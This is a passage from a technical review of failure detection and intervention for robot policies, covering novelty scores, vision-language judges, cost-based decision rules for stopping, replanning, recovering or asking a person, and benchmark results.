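Altogether, the language model flagged 130 of the 250 failures and 125 of the 250 successes, which is about what a coin toss would give. The autoencoder did slightly better, flagging 103 failures and 84 successes, though chance could explain that difference.

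Some of the false alarms came from the prompt, which told the model to flag anything that even slightly resembled a block or bowl. A stricter prompt would have produced fewer alarms, but the main problem was the policy, which failed about 30 percent of the time with no extra object on the table. In some failures, the arm kept reaching for empty parts of the workspace, which a description of the scene would not explain. The policy failed 54 percent of the time with lookalikes and 46 percent with neutral objects, so even a perfect lookalike detector would have predicted failure poorly here.

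### A fast score and a slow judgment

A language model may also take too long to respond. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use a fast novelty score to decide when to consult the slower model. Their system, AESOP, works in four steps:

1. An object detector describes the camera image in words, and a small language model turns the description into an embedding e.
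2. The monitor compares e with stored embeddings eᵢ from normal operation. In the simplest version, the score is −max cos(e, eᵢ), which is high if no stored scene resembles the current one.
3. If the score passes a threshold, the robot starts a cautious manoeuvre that keeps its fallback options open, and the monitor sends the description to a larger language model.
4. The larger model chooses whether to continue or which fallback to use, and the robot carries out the choice.

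The third step depends on how the robot plans. Suppose a delivery drone could make an emergency landing in a car park or a field. The controller constantly plans a normal route and a route to each landing site. The emergency routes have to be identical for the first K seconds, where K is the longest expected wait for an answer. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared stretch, usually slowing down, so both landing sites are still within reach when the answer arrives. The normal route also has to begin with the same action as the emergency routes, so that flying on for one more step always leaves at least one emergency route available.

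On the real drone's computer, object detection, the embedding and the planning each took less than 0.03 seconds on average. A reply from GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds and one from GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and set K to 4.3 seconds, which was long enough for 95 percent of 500 trial queries. About one answer in twenty could come too late for the guarantee to hold, although none did in their flights. GPT-4 would have been too slow, because the drone planned only ten seconds ahead.

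In 500 simulated flights with a hazard at a random moment, AESOP always reached the landing site that the language model had chosen. A controller that kept fallback plans but ignored the model's response delay did so in 23 percent of flights, and one that planned a fallback only after the answer arrived did so in 15 percent. AESOP's success rate follows from the design of its controller, and it shows that the robot can wait safely for the model's judgment, but not that the judgment is right.

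Sinha and colleagues tested the judgments separately, using written descriptions of unusual scenes an air taxi might encounter. The models had to distinguish hazards, such as a fighter jet, from harmless anomalies, such as a plane on a known flight path.

| Model | Hazards recognised | Harmless anomalies treated as hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, direct answer | 97% | 54% |
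| GPT-3.5, reasoning first | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4, direct answer | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 89% | 10% |

Reasoning before answering improved both GPT models' overall accuracy, but it causes most of the delay. The drone used GPT-3.5 with reasoning, which missed 18 percent of the hazards in this test.

The small embedding model was better than GPT-4 at the first step, identifying anomalies. On the air-taxi scenes, it was 93 percent accurate, compared with 86 percent for GPT-4 with reasoning. The embedding score has the advantage of being based on what this robot has already handled, whereas GPT-4 had to infer what would be normal.

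Comparing descriptions instead of images can also prevent false alarms about appearance. When a simulated car drove new routes, a score based on image embeddings wrongly flagged 57 percent of normal scenes, up from 5 percent on familiar routes. For the best text-based score, the rate rose from 5 to 19 percent. But Sinha and colleagues had corrected the descriptions for this comparison. With the object detector's uncorrected descriptions, no text-based score was more than 70 percent accurate on familiar routes.

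When the two stages run in sequence, the robot responds with a fallback only if both flag a hazard. If the fast score caught 90 percent of hazards and the language model recognised 89 percent of those, the robot would respond to about 80 percent of all hazards. If the policy failed in a familiar scene, the fast score would not flag the scene, so the language model would never assess it.

### Showing the model what has changed

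Rolland and colleagues use the same order in FIDeL, but their second stage can see the scene. The first stage divides the camera image into patches and compares their features with those in successful demonstrations. For each moment t of the demonstrations, it looks for the cheapest way to match the current patches with the stored ones, a method known as optimal transport:

W(t) = minimum over γ of Σ γ(p, q) · M(p, q), and score = the smallest W(t) over all t

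Here M(p, q) is the distance between the features of stored patch p and current patch q, and γ(p, q) is how much of p the method matches with q. Taking the smallest W(t) finds the moment in the demonstrations that looks most like the present, so a robot doesn't get a high score just for being slow.

Suppose an image has two patches. The demonstrations show a cup on the left and bare table on the right, but in the new image they are swapped. If a cup and bare table are 8 units apart, comparing each patch with the one in the same place gives an average distance of 8. Optimal transport matches cup with cup and table with table, for a distance near 0. This avoids alarms about small movements, but it may also hide a change that makes a policy fail, since moving the target object caused a large drop in success on LIBERO-Plus. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be less sensitive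 to fine differences.

When enough patches exceed their conformal thresholds, FIDeL queries Qwen 2.5, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It gives the model a description of the task, the matching image from a demonstration, the current image, and a heatmap of the patches that look most unusual. The model identifies what has changed and classifies it as harmless or as a failure.

To test this, Rolland and colleagues recorded BotFails, a set of 646 videos with 414,359 labelled images. The videos cover ten tasks, including making coffee, sorting screws and soldering. People controlled the arm remotely and introduced the anomalies on purpose. A second test used a learned policy performing a soldering task.

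With the filter, FIDeL caught 85.8 percent of failure images and cleared 74.8 percent of the rest. Weighted accuracy, which weights those two rates by how common each kind of image is, was 78.65 percent on BotFails and 77.71 percent on the soldering policy. Both figures were more than 20 percentage points above those of logpZO, the flow-based novelty score from FAIL-Detect. The filter recovered much of the true negative rate that FIDeL's novelty detector had lost by flagging harmless anomalies.

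FIDeL's novelty score was better than logpZO's even before filtering, with an AUROC of 0.705 on BotFails compared with 0.652, so the filter doesn't account for FIDeL's whole lead. A quarter of the images without a failure still triggered an alarm. An average BotFails video has about 640 images, so the share of successful rollouts with at least one false alarm could be much higher than a quarter.

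Like any AND rule, the filter can also remove correct alarms. In one soldering rollout, Rolland and colleagues found that it eliminated many false alarms but introduced a few misses. They warn that a novelty score that triggers the vision-language model too often would slow the monitor down.

### How well do current models judge?

The models in these experiments are old or small. *OLED* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on recordings of real robots doing five tasks. Its reported percentages correspond to 65 failures and 15 successes. The paper compared its own protocol with one that follows DoReMi, an earlier method that uses a vision-language model to check whether the conditions for the current step still hold. In *OLED*'s protocol, a language model writes rules for the task, a second model checks recent images against them, and a separate program decides when the evidence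 justifies an alarm.

| Model | Protocol | Failures caught (of 65) | False alarms (of 15) | Balanced accuracy | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | task rules | 42 | 2 | 0.76 | 9.0 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DoReMi | 59 | 5 | 0.79 | 6.2 s |
| DeepSeek Flash | task rules | 45 | 5 | 0.68 | 1.7 s |
| DeepSeek Flash | DoReMi | 32 | 9 | 0.45 | 1.2 s |
| Gemini-3-flash | task rules | 39 | 7 | 0.57 | 3.2 s |
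| Gemini-3-flash | DoReMi | 37 | 8 | 0.52 | 2.9 s |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | task rules | 48 | 7 | 0.64 | 7.9 s |
| Grok-4.7 | task rules | 53 | 11 | 0.54 | 7.2 s |
| Jev | task rules | 49 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.3 s |

GPT-6.1 Sol was the most accurate under both protocols, while Grok-4.7 and Gemini-3-flash were close to the 0.50 that a monitor would get by flagging everything. With only 15 successes, each false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by almost 7 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

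The best model was also among the slowest. At 20 steps per second, a robot takes 180 steps in nine seconds, more than in the average Square demonstration. Jev is much faster because it only assigns probabilities to fixed answers such as "violation", "normal" and "uncertain", instead of writing text. With Jev, the monitor also had the best timing in the comparison, but it either raised its alarm within 25 frames of the annotated problem or correctly stayed silent in only 39 percent of rollouts.

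The results depended as much on the protocol as on the model. DeepSeek Flash did worse than chance with DoReMi but reasonably well with task rules. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 17 more failures when switched to DoReMi and raised three more false alarms. The protocols also differed in their images and decision settings, so the wording of the prompt isn't the only possible cause. But Elhafsi and colleagues had already found that listing the same objects in a different order reversed their model's verdict on two scenes it had misjudged.

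The model's judgment also depends on what it can see. GPT-4o needed video to judge the box-closing task because, as Agia explains, it couldn't identify the lids or tell whether the robot had closed them unless it had seen the box open.

Good results on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. On recordings of 13 tasks with a Franka arm, Sun and colleagues' monitor caught 68 percent of failures but also flagged 60 percent of successes. Its balanced accuracy of 0.54 was still the highest of the methods they compared.

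### What can this particular policy handle?

The main objection to all these systems is that the language model has no information about the policy. On LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA almost always failed when the camera was moved, while π0.5 usually succeeded. A language model that receives only the scene and the instruction has to give the same answer for both policies. Its general knowledge can suggest whether a moved camera would cause problems for a competent robot, but not how a particular policy was trained.

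In one error from the driving test, the language model labeled a stop sign on a billboard harmless because the car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". That is a reasonable assumption about a car, but the simulated car treated the picture as a real sign and stopped in a dangerous place.

Engineers could describe the policy's strengths and weaknesses in the language model's prompt. Elhafsi and colleagues consider this incomplete, because someone has to write the description for each system, can overlook things, and has to update it as the system improves. Past results might be more reliable, and the regression in *VLA-Scope* already uses them to estimate how risky each type of change is. Engineers could also put the policy's past success rates in the prompt, but none of the systems described here does this.

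Another approach is to judge what happens instead of how the scene looks. While the robot is carrying an object, one rule used by Sun and colleagues treats a fall before a valid release as a violation, but allows the robot to put the object down along the way. Recognising that the robot has dropped a pen doesn't require knowing what the policy can do. In 40 rollouts across two simulated tasks, rules adapted from other tasks caught the same 12 of 20 failures as rules written from scratch, and raised false alarms in one of 20 successes instead of three. The drawback is that the monitor detects mistakes after they happen instead of predicting whether an unfamiliar scene will cause one.

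A third option is to train the judge on robot failures. *I-FailSense* (2025) fine-tunes a vision-language model to recognise when a robot's behaviour doesn't match its instruction, and reports 90 percent accuracy on simulated data. But when Sun and colleagues tested it on their 80 real recordings, it flagged all of them. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* tries to reduce the annotation work by combining many success-or-failure labels with a few written explanations. A judge trained this way learns about the policies that produced the failures, so, like other supervised failure predictors, it may have difficulty with new tasks and policies.

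Some monitors avoid the problem by not using a general model for this part of the decision. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) trains a lightweight monitor on the policy's own activations, which can contain information about how well that policy is performing. *RC-NF* (2026) models how the robot and the relevant objects normally move together during a task. On a simulated anomaly benchmark, its area under the curve was about 8 percent higher than that of the best competing method, in a comparison that included vision-language models. But like other novelty scores, it measures only how unusual the movement is and doesn't show whether the difference matters.

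The objection is weaker when the danger doesn't depend on the policy's skill. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose landing site is covered in burning debris. The drone may be able to land there, so a monitor that predicts only whether it will complete the landing could correctly predict success. A language model can identify the fire as a reason not to land without any information about how well the drone flies.

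## When should an alarm make the robot stop or ask for help?

When a robot stops mid-task, somebody usually has to walk over, check the scene and restart it. That is worth doing to keep the robot from dropping a full glass, but probably not to keep it from dropping a nut that it could pick up by itself. The right response to an alarm therefore depends on how much damage a failure would do and how much work a stop would create, as well as on the monitor's accuracy.

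### The decision rule

Let q be the probability that the rollout will fail if nobody intervenes, H the harm that an intervention would avert in that case, and C the cost of intervening. Carrying on risks an avoidable loss of q · H on average, while intervening costs C whether or not the robot needed it. The robot should therefore intervene when

q · H > C, or equivalently q > C / H

H is usually smaller than L, the full loss from the failure. If the intervention prevents the failure with probability r, then H = r · L. When an alarm comes too late for the intervention to work, H is zero, however accurate the alarm is.

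Suppose a person needs half a minute to answer a call and can always prevent the failure. If a dropped nut takes one minute to deal with, the robot should call when the probability of failure, q, is above 50 percent. If a spilled glass takes 15 minutes, it should call when q is above 3.3 percent.

A novelty score can't supply q. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure after a score s is

q = p · P(s | failure) / [p · P(s | failure) + (1 − p) · P(s | success)]

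where p is the policy's overall failure rate. The training data show only how common s is among demonstrations, and every term in the formula depends on outcomes. In the tests by Higham and colleagues, π0.5 failed in 1.4 percent of rollouts with new lighting and about 30 percent with a moved camera. With the costs above, a robot carrying a glass should call for help when the camera has moved but not when the lighting has changed, although both scenes are unfamiliar. An engineer could use recorded outcomes to turn the novelty score into a probability, but the result would be a failure predictor with a single input.

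Interventions can also ruin attempts that would have succeeded. If this happens with probability d, the rule becomes

q · r · L > (1 − q) · d · L + C

When C is negligible, this reduces to q > d / (r + d). In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition for a whole set of tasks, with the overall failure rate in place of q. They tested it on language-model agents, using a second model to predict failures and interrupt the agent. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, but on a question-answering benchmark its interruptions cut one agent's success rate from 64 to 38 percent.

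The interruptions helped slightly in ALFWorld, a simulated household where about 89 percent of attempts failed. A pilot with 50 tasks gave r = 12 percent and d = 56 percent, so interrupting should help when more than 82 percent of attempts fail. In the full test, the largest statistically significant gain in success was 2.8 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deployment. But if a robot fails only 5 percent of the time, 50 attempts would include just two or three failures, too few to estimate r.

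### When failures are rare

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and fails at 50 of them. The table compares two versions of FIPER, the monitor that combines novelty with scattered actions, on these attempts. The sensitive version has a true positive rate of 0.91 and a true negative rate of 0.65. For the strict version, the rates are 0.72 and 0.84.

| Version | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Worth acting on if H is more than |
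|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 46 | 333 | 12% | 8.3 × C |
| Strict | 36 | 152 | 19% | 5.2 × C |

Most alarms are wrong in both cases because there are 19 successes for every failure. The sensitive version raises about 190 more alarms and catches 9 or 10 more failures, so catching each extra failure takes about 20 more interventions. It is the better choice only if H is more than 20 times C, unless its earlier alarms also make the interventions more effective.

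Römer and colleagues measured these rates on test sets in which they had deliberately changed the conditions to make policies fail, so the rates will differ in ordinary use. A robot in a stable workplace may raise fewer false alarms, but its failures may also be harder to detect. The owner would need to measure both rates during the robot's normal work.

### The cost of an unnecessary reset

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested in *RESCUE* whether acting on alarms prevents failures. They saved the simulator and policy states throughout each rollout, then returned to those states to try different responses. The main tests used OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus.

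They first considered stopping the robot, resetting the scene and trying again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the running time of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. Let p be the failure rate, d now the share of failures that the monitor catches, S the average saving when it stops a failing attempt, and F the cost of a false alarm. The highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor still breaks even is

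f = p / (1 − p) · d · S / F

Every failed attempt in these tests ran out of time at step 220, and the scene then needed a reset anyway. Stopping such an attempt at the first step would save only the running time, equivalent to about 0.23 resets. A false alarm adds a reset and a new attempt, together equivalent to about 1.24 resets. Even a detector that identified every failure immediately would therefore save more than it wasted only if it raised false alarms in less than about 3 percent of OpenVLA-OFT's successes and 2 percent of π0.5's.

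One real monitor raised an alarm when the arm had made little progress for some time. It caught 88 percent of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but only at step 133 on average, so S was 0.09 and the break-even false-alarm rate was 1.0 percent. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25 percent, so acting on its alarms raised the cost of each completed task by 28 percent compared with never intervening.

No monitor was clearly better than never intervening on these two policies, although most had good detection scores. A predictor modelled on *SAFE* was set to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but its actual rate on new tasks was 26.5 percent. The predictor did better on versions of OpenVLA-OFT that the researchers had weakened with random movements, where it improved on never intervening in three of six evaluations. The improvement was largest when 34 percent of attempts failed.

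These results depend heavily on the assumption that a failure only wastes time. Suppose each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and the progress monitor's alarms always came early enough to prevent that damage. The break-even rate would then rise from 1 percent to about 11 percent, and the monitor would be worth using.

### Replanning, retreating and halting

Letting the policy choose its next actions again is less disruptive than a full reset. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to predict how the camera features should change if the current action chunk is working. If the actual features differ too much from the prediction for too long, the policy rewrites the rest of the chunk while the robot keeps moving.

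In simulated household tasks, the robot succeeded 31.5 percent of the time when it replanned after an alarm and 27.6 percent when it replanned at fixed intervals. Both methods gave the robot fresh observations and called the policy about the same number of times, so the timing of the alarm added 3.9 percentage points.

The alarm also worked better when it took the robot's actions into account. In a test with deliberate disturbances, the full monitor caught 77.9 percent of problems early enough to repair, with a false-alarm target of 5 percent. A version that predicted the next observations without the robot's actions caught 48.6 percent.

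The same alarm can help or harm depending on what the robot does next. The table shows how often each response turned a failure into a success (rescue) or a success into a failure (harm) in this test. It also shows the success rate when the monitor could intervene repeatedly.

| Response to the same first alarm | Rescue | Harm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the current chunk, then replan | 7.4% | 4.8% | 34.0% |
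| Replan freely | 10.1% | 8.9% | 39.8% |
| Replan, but continue from the actions already under way | 13.2% | 6.8% | 42.4% |
| Also keep more of the old plan when the alarm is weak | 16.9% | 2.8% | 47.6% |

The best response to an alarm changes the robot's plan less when the evidence of failure is weaker, which limits the damage from false alarms. On rollouts without added disturbances, this approach raised the success rate from 61.4 to 68.9 percent.

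*RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller correction. The policy samples two action chunks for each observation. If they disagree strongly twice in a row, the robot finds the most similar moment in the demonstrations, makes one movement towards the position recorded at that moment, and returns control to the policy. On LIBERO-Plus, this raised the success rates of three policies from 49.3 to 58.0 percent, from 70.0 to 73.7 and from 80.2 to 84.6. The gains were largest when the arm started in an unusual position. With changed lighting, two of the policies already succeeded more than 93 percent of the time, and their success rates fell by 0.2 points.

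A robot can also recover by returning to an earlier state or applying a short learned correction. *RoboRecover* (2026) reports that either improves recovery, and that a monitor helps choose when to intervene. On a real robot that packed reels, *RoboMonitor* detected 15 of 18 failures and triggered a prepared recovery, which worked in 13 of those 15 cases. The robot completed 35 of 40 trials, with no false recoveries.

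Retreating doesn't always help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues wrote a fixed recovery movement and counted the failed rollouts in which the robot still had about an even chance of success at some point.

| Policy | Rollouts it could still save by carrying on | Rollouts it could still save with the recovery movement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, changed scenes | 14 of 66 | 33 of 66 |
| π0.5, changed scenes | 25 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
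| OpenVLA-OFT, mildly weakened | 50 of 51 | 43 of 51 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, strongly weakened | 51 of 87 | 41 of 87 |

The movement takes 20 to 30 of the 220 steps, so a robot that could have finished without it may run out of time. Using this movement instead of a full reset made false alarms much less harmful, but for the two unweakened policies, the monitors still weren't clearly better than never intervening.

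Stopping can be dangerous. If a robot freezes while a pan is slipping from its grip, the pan will keep slipping. The recovery movement in *RESCUE* therefore lowers a held object and releases it before the arm pulls back. A sudden stop can also throw a load off a moving tray like the one Shangguan and colleagues used. A drone needs somewhere to land, so AESOP keeps its landing routes open.

### Asking a person

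A person can help with problems that retrying won't solve, such as an ambiguous instruction. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early system that decides when to ask. Given an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave", a language model lists possible next steps, adds the option "none of these", and assigns each option a probability.

KnowNo uses conformal prediction to find a threshold that the correct option's probability usually exceeds, based on a calibration set of scenarios with known answers. The robot keeps every option above that threshold. It acts if only one remains and asks for help otherwise. For example, if the threshold is 0.3 and the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.40 to the metal bowl and 0.05 to neither, the robot asks which bowl the person means. With a threshold of 0.45, it would pick up the plastic one.

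For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest probability given to a correct option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. In a test where a real arm sorted food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, the target success rate was 75 percent. The robot reached 74 percent with help and 38 percent without, but it asked for help in 92 percent of trials. The guarantee limits errors but not how often the robot asks for help, and it assumes that people answer correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever step they choose.

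Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out every step. Their robot samples ten plans from its policy, and a world model predicts the result of each. A vision-language model then describes the predicted results and compares them with the instruction. If one result fits, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks a question. If the only remaining option is "none of these", it asks a person to take control, and the policy later learns from that correction.

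The table shows the average share of steps on which a person helped. EnsembleDAgger calls for help when several trained policies disagree.

| Task | Yuan and colleagues | Person watching (HG-DAgger) | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin, real robot | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block, real robot | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Square, simulation | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

These figures count a question as a single step, although answering one can take longer. For a person who has to stop other work, the interruption may be a bigger burden than answering the question. ThriftyDAgger's budget limits how often the robot asks, but it doesn't compare the burden of a request with the harm it would prevent. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) comes closer to the decision rule, with a planner that weighs the value of completing the task against the burden of interaction.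 *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a model to use a VLA's uncertainty over time to recognise when the VLA needs help, and finds that detailed human labels give the most reliable requests.

### When a novelty alarm is worth its false alarms

A novelty alarm can sound before the arm moves, when the robot isn't holding anything and has done no damage. It also doesn't need recorded outcomes, so an owner can use it before the robot has ever failed. If it works on camera images alone, it doesn't need access to the policy, so an owner can use it even when the company that sells the policy doesn't reveal its internals.

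False alarms from a detector of unfamiliar observations are acceptable when a failure would be bad enough. In the LIBERO-Plus tests with π0.5, 11 percent of the alarms from a perfect detector of changed scenes would have come in rollouts that failed. Acting on such alarms makes sense if the harm prevented is more than about nine times the harm done by the interruption. If a call for help takes half a minute, the failure would have to lose at least four and a half minutes. For new lighting alone, where 1.4 percent of rollouts failed, it would have to lose about 36 minutes. A failure would easily be that harmful for a robot carrying boiling water past a child, but not for one sorting plastic blocks.

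Novelty is also a useful check on the failure predictor, which may estimate a low risk only because its training data included nothing like the current situation. *SEVI* tests this in robots that learn by trial and error. Its safety predictor estimates both the risk of an action and how well its training data support that estimate. A separate recovery policy takes over if the risk is high or the support is weak.

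A real arm learning to insert a USB connector had 32 unsafe events per three-hour session when only high risk triggered recovery, and 15 when weak support could also trigger it. The final success rate rose from 66 to 83 percent. Across this task and two simulated ones, using both signals resulted in 23.5 percent fewer unsafe events than using risk alone and 31.1 percent fewer than using weak support alone. The support signal comes from a predictor trained on labelled safety violations, so it isn't a pure novelty score. Still, the result shows that unfamiliarity can add information that a risk estimate misses.

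The two kinds of alarm can work in sequence, with cheap responses first. *RoboBRIDGE* (2026) follows a similar principle after a failure: a quick check runs throughout the task, and only a confident alarm halts the robot and starts a slower diagnosis, which selects the least costly correction that should be enough. An owner who has both a novelty score and a failure predictor could proceed as follows:

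1. Before the arm moves, check the scene for novelty. If it is unfamiliar and a failure would be severe, ask a person. If a failure would be minor, start slowly.
2. During the rollout, compare the predicted probability of failure with C / H for each available response. Replanning costs little, so it needs less evidence than a halt.
3. If the predictor's own input is unfamiliar, don't rely on a low estimate. Use the failure rate from earlier rollouts in unfamiliar scenes, or a cautious guess if there are none.
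4. If the alarm continues after replanning, put down any load safely and call a person.

The failure predictor should run in familiar scenes too, whereas the one in *VLA-Scope* starts only after the shift detector has raised its flag.
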